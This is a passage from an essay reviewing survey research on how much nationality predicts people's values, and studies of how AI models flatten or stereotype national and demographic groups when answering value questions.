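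These percentages describe variation among the averages of samples, such as classes of students or groups of managers. Averaging removes the disagreement within each sample, so country must account for a smaller share of the variation among the individuals in those samples. Taras and colleagues note that Hofstede acknowledged a share of 4.2% for the answers to his survey, and that a later analysis of his data put it between 1% and 7%. Those figures may be too low for the underlying values, because random error in individual answers adds to the apparent disagreement within countries.

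The result also seems to conflict with the finding of Akaliyski and colleagues that nations account for most of the variation among averages for towns and regions. The likely explanation is that the averages cover different kinds of groups. A town's average combines nurses, managers and pensioners, which removes most of the differences between them. Many of the samples in the 558 studies came from a single occupation or age group, and they came from different decades, so those differences remained. Places in the same country can therefore have similar averages even when the people in each place differ by class and occupation.

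Taras and colleagues compared country with other ways of grouping the samples. Occupation, with only seven categories, accounted for nearly half of the variation in power distance. It also accounted for more of the variation in individualism than country did, but less of the variation in masculinity (12.8%, compared with 18.5% for country). Age and gender accounted for little of the variation. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

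Some of Taras and colleagues' other alternatives to the nation, such as economic freedom, corruption and long-term unemployment, are characteristics of countries, so a developer would still have to know a user's country to apply them. They also favour groupings with few categories relative to the variation they explain. That preference is sensible in a theory of culture, but a computer can look up an average for each of 200 countries as easily as for each of seven occupations.

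Researchers can also compare groups by the percentage of answers they share. *A New Way to Look at the Data* reports an average overlap of 97% between men and women and 96% between age groups. The two countries in the worked example would overlap by about 74%. Yet people born in 1946 or earlier overlapped by only 65% with people born after 1990 on the importance of stimulation, meaning excitement and novelty. A grouping that hardly matters for most values can therefore divide people more on one value than a wide gap between countries does.

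### Regions and ethnic groups inside countries

Minkov and Hofstede found that regional averages clustered by country even in sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers had drawn borders with little regard for language or culture. On 26 WVS questions about values, 58 of 64 regions in seven African countries grouped with others from the same country.

Van Pinxteren (2019) points out in *National Culture and Africa Revisited* that regional averages can conceal ethnic differences. If two ethnic groups disagree but each makes up half of every region, all the regions will have the same average. He therefore repeated the test with ethnolinguistic groups, which people identify with through their ethnicity or home language. He took the answers from the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, and used 32 questions that had some relation to known cultural dimensions. The two studies had five countries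 in common.

| Country | Regions in the largest national cluster | Ethnolinguistic groups in the largest national cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Ghana | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Mali | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| South Africa | 9 of 9 | 8 of 13 |
| Zambia | 6 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| All five | 41 of 47 (87%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

Across 26 African countries, 126 of 187 ethnolinguistic groups, or 67%, clustered by nation. All 12 groups in Liberia fell into one cluster, while the 14 in Uganda were spread over nine. Van Pinxteren concludes that data on national culture are usable for some African countries but not others, and that no single pattern holds across the continent.

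The 67% could be too high because many of the questions concerned the president, parliament and the state of the economy, and people who live under the same government may answer these alike for reasons unrelated to culture. It could also be too low because some groups had as few as 50 respondents. If differences between groups made up 5% of the variation among individuals, an average of 50 people would be only 72% reliable, and chance alone would move some groups into the wrong cluster.

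Regions within a country can also pass such tests. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* analysed the answers of 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia. The regions differed along a dimension from individualism to collectivism, much as countries do, and wealth was related to the differences at both levels. By this standard, Russian regions are meaningful cultural units too, so a developer cannot choose the nation merely because its averages are meaningful.

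### People who share a religion across borders

Religious groups offer a different test, because their members live in many countries. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) used WVS answers to measure the cultural distance between religious groups. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, the data covered 243,118 people in 88 countries, surveyed between 2005 and 2019.

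Their measure, the cultural fixation index or CF_ST, adapts a statistic from genetics. Like ρ, it is the share of variation that lies between groups. For a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, it is

CF_ST = (p₁ − p₂)² / (4p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who say yes in each group and p̄ is their average. If 30% of one group and 70% of the other say yes, the index is 0.16. For comparison, *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites earlier work that found values of 0.10 to 0.20 between countries and up to 0.12 within them.

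People who shared a religion were more alike than people who did not, both within and across countries. Christians, Jews and Buddhists were fairly similar to non-religious people on many dimensions, while Hindus, Druze and people who worship ancestors differed from them much more.

White and colleagues nevertheless found that nation-states predicted people's answers better than religious traditions did. This fits Inglehart and Welzel's observation that Nigerian Muslims were closer to Nigerian Christians than to Indian Muslims. Nigerian Muslims can still share more with Indian Muslims than Nigerian Christians do. A developer who can use only one label will usually do better with country, but religion adds information that country does not.

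### How the question and the year change the share

Countries differ much more on some topics than on others, which a single figure for "values" doesn't show. *Religion and global cultural diversity* also used the cultural fixation index, and found that countries differed 5 to 10 times more in their emphasis on religion than in their emphasis on family, politics or work. Countries also differed most on religion when people chose which qualities children should learn.

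This matters for the Inglehart–Welzel map because several of its ten questions are about religion or closely related to it, including those on God, abortion and whether children should learn religious faith. Inglehart and Welzel chose questions that show how societies differ. A map made from questions about work and family life would probably show countries much closer together, relative to the disagreement within each country.

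The share also changes over time. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev measured the standard deviation of country averages on 40 questions asked in every wave of the WVS. It rose for 27 of them. The increase was 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Most of the growth occurred in the first five waves, after which the differences between countries levelled off.

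Australia and Pakistan, for example, have grown further apart in their views on obedience and divorce. When the survey first reached each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On a scale from 0 to 1, average acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

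A 141% increase in the standard deviation multiplies the between-country variance by nearly six. If country had accounted for 10% of the variation in views on homosexuality at the start, and disagreement within countries had stayed the same, country's share would have reached 39%. The real increase in that share may be smaller, because disagreement within a country may grow once its people no longer condemn something almost unanimously. Still, a 1980s estimate of the between-country share could be badly out of date on sexual morality but fairly accurate on other subjects.

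### Agreement with ten AI models in Europe

All this evidence concerns people's values, but a developer may also want to know whether a person's country predicts how closely a model's answers match that person's own. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* tested this with the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, from Ghent University, chose it over the older WVS partly because models have probably seen the WVS's questions and published results during training.

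They selected 47 questions on subjects such as trust, climate change, gay and lesbian rights, and the European Union. They put these to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times in English, without naming a country, kept each model's most frequent answer, and then dropped eight questions that at least one model had not answered.

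For each person p and model m, the alignment score was

A(p, m) = (1/n) Σ [1 − |a_p − a_m| / R],

where the sum runs over n questions, a_p and a_m are the person's and the model's answers, and R is the number of options. The average score ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. The two highest averages belonged to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tended to choose the middle of the scale. A model that does so is never very far from anyone.

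The models agreed most with people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and least with people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. They also agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or less religious. The table shows some of the largest and smallest gaps, averaged over the ten models.

| Grouping | Groups compared | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
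| Religious denomination | Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| Feeling about household income | Most and least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Gender | Women and men | 0.010 |

The gap between countries was wider than the gap between groups defined by any one of the 15 social characteristics. This may be partly because there were 30 countries and far fewer religions or income groups, so an extreme score was more likely among the countries. The researchers therefore also calculated how much of the variation in individual scores each kind of information could predict. They fitted statistical models to nine-tenths of the respondents and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had used every tenth for testing.

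Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in agreement with Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. All 15 social characteristics together, including education, income, occupation, religion and age, explained about as much as country did, or less.

Each kind of information explained some variation that the other did not. For example, a Bulgarian's education helps predict her agreement with a model even when her nationality is known. Together, the two explained from 27.8% of the variation for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, leaving more than half unexplained for every model.

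Allowing for interactions between the characteristics improved the predictions only slightly. Education, for example, seems to make a similar difference in most of the countries. A developer could therefore estimate the effects of country and education separately instead of collecting a large sample of graduates in every country.

### Why population make-up does not explain the gaps

An earlier example showed that two populations can have different averages merely because one has more graduates. The European study tested this explanation by reweighting its respondents. If a country had a smaller share of graduates than the combined sample, its graduates received more weight, and the researchers adjusted for the other social characteristics in the same way. If population make-up explained the gaps between countries, reweighting should have removed most of them.

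It barely changed the differences between countries. For nine of the ten models, the standard deviation of the country averages fell by between 1% and 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's, for example, fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The largest reduction was 15%, for Mistral Large, whose scores had differed least between countries.

Swedes and Bulgarians of similar education, income and religion therefore still differ in how much they agree with AI models. This is good evidence against replacing countries with demographic categories, at least in Europe. It does not show that national culture causes the difference, since the countries also differ in media, party politics and experience of communism. Reweighting also cannot adjust for characteristics the survey did not record.

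### Agreement with a model is not the same as values

The European figures of 15% to 22% are the between-country share of variation in people's agreement with a model, not in their values, so they are not comparable to the 16% to 21% that Taras and colleagues reported. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, everyone in one country answers 1 and everyone in another answers 5. Country would explain all of the variation in their values, but their agreement with the model would not vary, because both populations are two points away from it.

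Country can also explain a larger share of the variation in alignment scores than in a typical answer, because each person's score averages dozens of answers and much of their random error cancels out. The share also depends on the model. Among the same 50,116 people, country explained 7.3% of the variation in scores for one model and 27.8% for another.

The results also depended on the choice of questions. The survey includes 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each describes a person with a certain value and asks respondents how much they resemble that person. On these questions, country explained much less of the variation in agreement with the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to the social characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country remained much more informative than those characteristics.

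*People Are Not Just Their Countries* suggests that the broader questions may partly reflect a country's political climate and media. This agrees with Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in different countries have much in common in their basic values. A national target may therefore be more useful for a chatbot that discusses climate policy or European integration than for one that helps users decide how to spend their lives.

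### How much a zone can add

No cultural zone can capture more variation among individuals than the countries inside it. Because a zone consists of whole countries, the total variance divides into three parts:

total = between zones + between countries in the same zone + within countries.

Countries capture the first two parts, and zones capture only the first. Suppose countries account for 10% of the variation in answers about divorce, and three-fifths of this lies between zones, so zones account for 6%. If the worldwide standard deviation is 2.5 points, the typical error in predicting one person's answer is 2.50 points with no information, 2.42 when the person's zone is known, and 2.37 when their country is known.

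In this example, an individual user would therefore lose almost nothing if zones replaced countries, but only because neither predicts an individual's values well. The loss would be much greater if the aim were to represent nations, since zones would miss two-fifths of the differences between them. A zone's larger sample may make up for this loss where a country has only a few respondents, but not where it has a thousand.

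Some zones also contain countries that differ widely. Van Pinxteren cites an analysis by Beugelsdijk and Welzel that scored countries from 0 to 100 on three cultural dimensions. Sub-Saharan African countries spanned 18 points on individualism, 30 on trust and 50 on a dimension from duty to joy. They all belong to the African-Islamic zone, which also includes North Africa and much of the Middle East. A shared target for the zone might suit its members fairly well on individualism, but it would be far from some of them on duty and joy.

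### Whether clustering recovers the zones

Inglehart and Welzel reported that an algorithm grouped countries into roughly the same cultural zones they had drawn. This suggests that the zones are not arbitrary, but the result depends on what the algorithm compares. For example, the Moral Machine's clusters, which are based on choices about self-driving cars, put Japan with Pakistan.

The same ten survey topics can give countries different neighbours, depending on how distance is calculated. De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2020), in *The network structure of cultural distances*, rebuilt the map for 54 countries with data from 2010 to 2014. The two dimensions again captured 71% of the variation among country averages. They then calculated a second distance that also counts how answers relate to one another. For example, two countries may have identical averages on the importance of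 God and on abortion, but in one, nearly everyone who considers God important may reject abortion, while in the other the two views may have little connection.

The correlation between the new distances and the map's was 0.61, so either measure accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the other. The world was more culturally diverse by the new measure than the map suggests. People in two countries in the same zone can give similar answers on average, while their beliefs relate to one another differently in each country.

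Taras and colleagues searched for cultural groups without fixing their number in advance. They found four to eight, depending on the dimension, which is close to the number of zones on the map, but the groups did not follow geography. The four groups for individualism mainly reflected personal and national wealth, with richer people more individualist. The data covered only work-related values, so a similar search using questions about religion might come closer to the map's zones.

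Van Pinxteren's clusters offer a limited test of the African-Islamic zone. Algeria, Egypt and Morocco fell into one cluster, as one would expect if Arab countries shared a culture, but Tunisia and Sudan each fell into a different one. Because he asked for 35 clusters, the analysis was bound to separate countries that a map with eight zones would combine. The results show that the zone has internal divisions, but its members could still be closer to one another than to the rest of the world.

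Even with well-drawn zones, a developer would have trouble telling which one a model belongs to. Nguyen and Ahmad compared the differences between models with the variation from rewording or repeating a prompt. They could assess 117 cases, each consisting of one model answering one question. In 42% of them, this variation was larger than the typical difference between models.

### Changing boundaries and the Philippines

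The zones have also changed between editions of the map. In the 2005 edition, Estonia belonged to an ex-communist zone. The 2015 edition had a separate Baltic zone, and the 2023 edition has neither zone.

Such changes can be justified, since new surveys add countries and a label such as "ex-communist" becomes less informative as the communist period recedes. But a developer who used zone averages as targets would have to change a model's behaviour after each revision, even for users whose opinions had stayed the same. National borders also change, but much less often, and not because researchers have found a better way to group countries.

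The best-known odd placement is the Philippines, which lies in Southeast Asia but falls in the map's Latin American zone. The usual explanation is that Spain ruled the islands for more than three centuries and left a largely Catholic population. On this view, the placement supports the theory behind the zones, because a common heritage has produced similar values on opposite sides of the Pacific.

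It also shows how much a zone depends on the questions asked. The map gives considerable weight to God, abortion and national pride, and devout Catholic countries might well agree on these. That is no reason to assume Filipinos also resemble Mexicans in how they speak to an older relative or settle a dispute at work. Malaysia or Indonesia might be a better guide on those habits. If a developer lacked recent data for the Philippines and used the Latin American average instead, Ana, the Filipino nurse in Milan, might get sensible advice about her parish but poor advice about her mother-in-law.

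### Huntington's thesis in survey data

Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart tested Huntington's thesis more directly in *Islamic Culture and Democracy* (2002). They compared political and social attitudes in Western and Muslim societies, using surveys conducted in 75 societies from 1995 to 2001 and controlling for differences such as economic development. Huntington had argued that democracy and individual rights were distinctively Western ideas, so he would have expected a wide gap in political values.

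Norris and Inglehart agreed with Huntington that religious traditions have a lasting effect on values but, unlike him, they found the widest gap between Western and Muslim societies in attitudes to gender equality and sexual morality, including homosexuality, abortion and divorce. This gap was widest among the young, because younger generations in the West had become more liberal than their elders while those in Muslim societies had not. Attitudes to democracy were surprisingly similar. People in Muslim societies were more willing than people in the West to give religious leaders a public role, but so were people in many other parts of the world.

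Those surveys are now about a quarter of a century old, and they show averages for whole societies. Jackson and Medvedev's later results support the same conclusion, since homosexuality, divorce and abortion were among the seven questions on which countries moved furthest apart. Knowing a user's civilization may therefore help to predict opinions on sexual morality, but it is much less useful for predicting opinions on democracy. A developer who made a chatbot less favourable to elections for users in Muslim countries, believing that this reflected their values, would misrepresent most of them.

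## What models do when told a person's country or group

People in the same country disagree so widely that a chatbot should adjust its guesses about a user's values only slightly when it learns her nationality. Researchers have tested whether models do this, looking for two faults. A model can flatten a group by making its members' answers vary less than they really do. It can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Either fault can arise with any label, such as a country, zone, religion or age group.

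### More accurate, but closer to the group

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, drew 1,000 respondents and 55 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with five questions from each of eleven subject areas. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, they received no information about the user. In the second, they received a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the third, they received a conversation in which the person mentioned such facts while asking for career or investment advice. Because the profiles gave a continent but no country, the results apply to identity categories and very large regions, and to nations only by analogy.

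Accuracy was the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over everyone. Some questions get high or low answers from nearly everyone, which raises the correlation, so models could score up to 0.60 without any information about the user. Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27.

The researchers then checked whether the models' answers resembled the person or just the person's group. They defined a group's centre as the median answer of its members to each question. A model homogenised person u if

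‖M_u − C_g‖ < ‖H_u − C_g‖,

where M_u is the model's list of answers for that person, H_u is the person's own list, C_g is the centre of group g, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom this holds, averaged over the six attributes. When the researchers used another real member of the group in place of the model, the rate was about 50%.

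| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
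| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

A model could get a high rate by giving everyone moderate answers. To rule this out, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among the 1,000 people 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. Shuffling should barely change such a model's rate. If the real rate exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the model's answers depend on the person's actual group. Five models passed for all six attributes, Qwen2.5 7B for three and Llama 3.1 8B for one.

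The test shows that group labels contribute to the effect, but not how much of the 83% they explain. Qwen2.5 7B homogenised 69% of people but passed the test for only half of the attributes, so moderate answers probably explain much of its closeness to group centres.

The 50% baseline also makes the models look worse than they are. Someone who knows only that a man is 57 and works as a clerk in Europe can at best guess what such men typically think. Typical answers are close to the group's centre by definition, so even an ideal guesser would score far above 50%. A high rate shows that a profile cannot make a chatbot's answers personal, but it does not show that the model has misused the profile.

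### Why conversations reduced the effect

The average homogenisation rate fell from 66% to 44% when models were given conversations instead of profiles. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of labels prompts a group stereotype, whereas a conversation adds details about the individual to the same facts. They tested this by cutting the career conversations short. GPT-5.1's rate was 81% with a profile, 85% after one turn of conversation, 81% after three and 24% after five. DeepSeek-V3's fell more gradually, while Qwen2.5 72B's was still 73% after five turns. Each turn added other details, but the first already contained 71% of the demographic keywords, so the later falls cannot be due to missing labels.

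However, four of the seven models were less accurate after a conversation than with no information at all, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, whose homogenisation rates had fallen most. Their answers had moved away from the group's without moving closer to the person's. This is probably because another model, GPT-5, wrote the users' side of the conversations from the respondents' demographic details. It had to invent the rest, and invented details can't reveal what a real respondent values.

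The researchers also tested four models with 80 real conversations from the PRISM dataset. Three of the models gave answers that were clearly further from the group centres than when they were given a profile. The test did not measure whether these answers were closer to the users' own values.

### How much variety a good guess would keep

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured flattening more directly, as

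r = s_model / s_people,

where s_model is the standard deviation of a model's answers for people in one country and s_people is that of their real answers. A value of 1 means equal variety. Models received descriptions of about 60 words, called personas, of respondents in twelve countries, and gave one answer per persona to each question. A persona covered age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and the person's position on both axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

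A single guess per persona cannot reproduce all the variety in a country's answers, because people with the same persona disagree. The guess with the smallest squared error is the average answer of everyone who fits the persona, and Ziaei estimates that such guesses would correlate with people's actual answers at about r = 0.31. The square of r is the share of variance explained, so the personas accounted for only about a tenth of the disagreement within a country. Even these ideal guesses would lose more than two-thirds of the spread, measured as standard deviation.

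Ziaei also gave the same personas to one model at successive stages of its training. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had learned only to continue text, gave answers that varied more than people's, with an r of 1.22. Instruction tuning, the next stage, trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. It cut r to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Because the personas stayed the same, the choice of unit cannot explain the loss of variety. But the base model's average error was also larger, so some of its variety was probably random.

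The loss was also uneven across countries. The base model's spread was nearly the same for the five Western countries as for the other seven, but after instruction tuning, r was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the rest. Further training on WVS answers produced the most accurate model in the study, which chose the exact answer 57.9% of the time. Its r was 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria. The Nigerian figure is well below 0.31, so the model probably ignored differences that the personas described.

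One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). This model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. A developer may well want a chatbot to answer 1 everywhere, but that is a wrong prediction of what Kenyans think and would mislead a charity planning a campaign there.

The form of the prompt also made the answers more uniform. GPT-4o likewise answered 1 for everyone, but its answers varied again when it gave a percentage for each option and the researcher drew answers at random according to those percentages. Accuracy fell by 12 points, as expected, since a random draw matches an individual less often than the most common answer does.

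### Labels that count for too much

Another way to detect stereotyping is to compare how much of the variation in answers group membership explains for a model and for real people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) did this for four models in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using 16 WVS questions and ten questions from a survey of Americans. Political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. On the WVS questions, three of the four models overstated the share explained by group membership in at least 30 of 32 combinations of question and group. The median excess for these models was 9 to 14 percentage points.

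Chance probably explains part of this excess. Chen and colleagues calculated the human shares from the full surveys, but simulated only about 100 people per question. If 100 people fall at random into seven groups, group membership will still account for about 6% of the variation in their answers on average, though this is far too little to explain a figure of 67%.

Flattening differences within groups and treating group membership as decisive can be the same error, because flattening can make a country look more important than it is. In the earlier example, country accounted for 10% of the variation in answers about divorce, and the overall standard deviation was 2.5 points. The variance is then 0.625 between countries and 5.625 within them. If a model gets every national average right but halves the standard deviation within each country, the variance within countries falls to 1.41, and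 country's share of the total rises to 0.625 / (0.625 + 1.41), or 31%.

The models also made poor use of the labels. When they gave a single answer to a WVS question, they matched the person's answer 17% to 25% of the time. Choosing the most common real answer among people with the same demographics matched 39% of the time. Asking the models for percentages made the overall distribution of answers far more realistic, but group membership still influenced the answers too much.

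A model can even get the amount of difference between groups right but be wrong about which groups differ. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found that models usually came close to the centre of people's survey answers but rarely reproduced which groups resembled each other.

### When models agree more than people do

Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in anthropology in 1986, estimates a group's shared answers when there is no answer key. Suppose an anthropologist asks villagers which illnesses are contagious. If the village has a common body of belief, the people who agree most with everyone else probably know it best. The method uses this agreement to give each person a competence score, which measures closeness to the consensus, whether or not the consensus is correct. It then averages the answers, giving more weight to people with higher scores.

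Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the method to ten countries and 146 WVS questions in twelve domains. For each country and domain, they calculated how closely every respondent's answers correlated with everyone else's. A factor analysis of these correlations shows how much of the agreement a single shared pattern can explain. They repeated this with models and compared the two:

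D = V_models − V_people,

where V is the share of variation explained by the strongest pattern. If D is positive, the models agree with one another more than people do. The researchers also counted how often the models' consensus answer, rounded to the nearest option, matched the people's.

| Pattern | Example | Matching answers, more and less diverse countries | D, more and less diverse countries |
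|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus inflation | Perceptions of corruption | 80%, 88% | +0.23, +0.12 |
| Heterogeneity gap | Science and technology | 36%, 48% | +0.20, +0.15 |
| Consensus gap | Happiness and well-being | 44%, 36% | −0.03, −0.31 |

Consensus inflation means that models' answers match the human consensus but exaggerate its strength, as they did on religious values. In a heterogeneity gap, models agree with one another on answers that people did not give. In a consensus gap, people agree but the models don't. The clearest consensus gap was on questions about happiness and well-being in ethnically less diverse countries such as Germany and Japan. The sample questions on this topic are about whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or cash. They cover living conditions rather than values, and most people in Germany or Japan could probably answer "never".

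Agreement among the models is not comparable to agreement among a country's people. The 60 simulated respondents for each country came from giving ten models six versions of the prompt. The prompts gave no personal details and mostly asked how someone from the country would answer. All ten models could correctly give the typical Peruvian answer, so their agreement doesn't show that they would predict that all Peruvians agree. Their agreement does suggest that a developer can't recover Peruvians' disagreements just by combining several models.

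The ten countries also provide a weak test of the nation as a unit. If national consensus is easier to represent in countries with fewer ethnic divisions, models should have matched people's answers better in Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands than in Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States. Pothugunta and Lalor found no significant difference in any of the twelve domains after correcting for multiple tests, but with five countries in each group, the test could have detected only a large difference.

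### A country's name and its language

Users can reveal where they come from by saying so or by writing in their own language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* separated these two signals in ten dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage and caring for ageing parents. Some versions included a sentence such as "I am from India", in English or in the local language, and others used the local language without naming the country. The study tested three models, and two other models scored their advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table gives average scores for the three tested models.

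| Country | Local language, country not named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |

The first two columns differ only in the country's name, and the last two only in the language. Naming Mexico or China made the advice about half a point more collectivist, while switching between English and the local language made almost no difference for those countries on average. But the effect of language varied by model. Using the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference.

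Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries on the paper's survey-based scale, but the models stereotyped it as collectivist, and naming the country was enough to make their advice more collectivist. A Japanese user who mentions her nationality may therefore get less suitable advice than if she had left it out.

That survey-based scale is rough. It places Japan at the very top for acceptance of divorce and Nigeria at the very bottom, but a country's real average could reach either end only if every respondent gave the most extreme answer. The scale probably shows where countries stand relative to one another, so changes in the advice are better evidence than the gap between the advice and the surveys. The study also relied on machine translation and on AI judges whose scores had a correlation of only 0.58, and no users rated the advice.

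### Flattening over time

A country label can also produce an outdated picture of the population. Daryani and colleagues found that models' pictures of countries are several years behind the surveys, a lag they call temporal flattening. The same models were better at preserving differences between countries. The researchers compared the spread of countries on four models' maps with the spread on the survey map, along two axes, and only three of the eight comparisons showed significant compression. The compression was strongest for Claude Opus 4.8, which reproduced 65% of the spread between traditional and secular countries.

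To test whether models can date a country's changes correctly, the researchers compared each step in a model's account with the real change over the same years. They then shuffled the model's steps among the periods. If a model reproduces only the general trend toward more secular and self-expressive values, shuffling should make little difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the only model whose steps matched the real changes better in their original order in every version of the test. All four models also exaggerated how much values changed in Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, where they had hardly changed. The models seem to apply a worldwide trend to countries that did not follow it.

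Models that distinguish between countries on the map's questions may not do so on other questions. Eriksson and colleagues tested four models on everyday norms and found that they understated the differences between societies by more than half. The researchers also tried two alternative prompts, but the differences were too small in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. Telling the models that most of the survey's participants were university students helped little. Rewording the prompt is therefore unlikely to correct this error.

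### Whether agreement carries over to other issues

A developer who finds that a model matches Egyptians' views on religion might assume it also matches their views on authority at work. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested a related assumption using the later version of Hofstede's framework, which has six cultural dimensions instead of four. They divided 65 countries among five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked each model to answer a 24-question survey as people from its assigned countries would.

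The researchers sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then again using every smaller subset of them. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when two groupings agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. The index was near 0 with only one or two dimensions. It rose above 0.8 with most of the dimensions, but a subset that large is bound to produce a similar grouping.

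The pattern was much the same in Hofstede's data from real people. Countries that resemble each other on individualism may therefore differ on other dimensions, so one civilizational bloc may not work for every topic. The evidence about models is less direct, because Khan and colleagues tested whether countries stay in the same clusters, not whether a model that matches Egyptians on one topic also matches them on another. Each model also answered for only 13 countries, so differences between models could have affected the clusters.

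Their other experiments show how much the prompt matters. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for words instead of numbers, often changed the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. When asked to answer as people from 15 countries, the models gave answers that were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Using software to optimise the prompt on survey data reduced this ratio to 1.9. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones follow country prompts better.

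### Separating the model, the prompt and the unit

None of these experiments changes only the unit. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They asked twelve models to predict average survey answers in ten countries, and prompted them to answer in four ways: as a typical human, as a typical person from the country, as individuals with given demographics, or as individuals whose values the prompt described.

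Abels and colleagues found that describing a person's values in the prompt gave the most accurate average answers for most combinations of model and country, with the largest improvements for countries such as Ghana. Adding nationality helped a great deal when the prompt contained only demographics, but much less when it described the person's values. This suggests that models use nationality mainly as a clue to values they have not been told. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the unit, because the descriptions came from respondents' own survey answers and so contained far more information than a country's name. Even with these descriptions, the models' answers varied much less than people's, so changing the unit does not by itself prevent flattening.

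Most of the evidence also concerns survey answers rather than advice. A model that predicts a Catholic woman opposes divorce could still give her a fair account of her options. Many of the prompts asked models to imitate or predict someone, whereas ordinary chatbots more often just learn where the user comes from. Wedgwood and colleagues found that this information alone did not bring GPT-5.4's answers closer to those of people in the user's country.

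An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same models different labels for the same people. The labels would be each person's cultural zone, country, religion and the type of values they hold, plus month of birth as a control because it should be unrelated to values. Researchers would test every label on each model before and after instruction tuning, asking for both single answers and percentages. They would also calculate how much variety an ideal guesser could keep with each label.

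| Result | Likely source of the flattening |
|---|---|
| It is equally strong for every label, including month of birth, and weaker before instruction tuning | The model's training |
| It disappears when the model gives percentages | The prompt |
| It is no stronger than an ideal guesser's | The label contains too little information |
| It exceeds an ideal guesser's for some labels but not for others | The unit |

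The same people would then describe a dilemma of their own and rate several pieces of advice, without knowing which label the model had received. If they preferred the advice based on their nationality to advice based on their zone, religion or month of birth, there would be a practical case for using nationality.

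## Who has the standing to say what a group values

Even if users preferred advice based on their nationality, that would show only that nationality is useful information about them. Neither that preference nor a perfect survey would show that a nation has any right to have AI systems match its values. Whether it has that right depends on who or what holds its values, and why anyone else should defer to them.

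### What it means for a nation to value something

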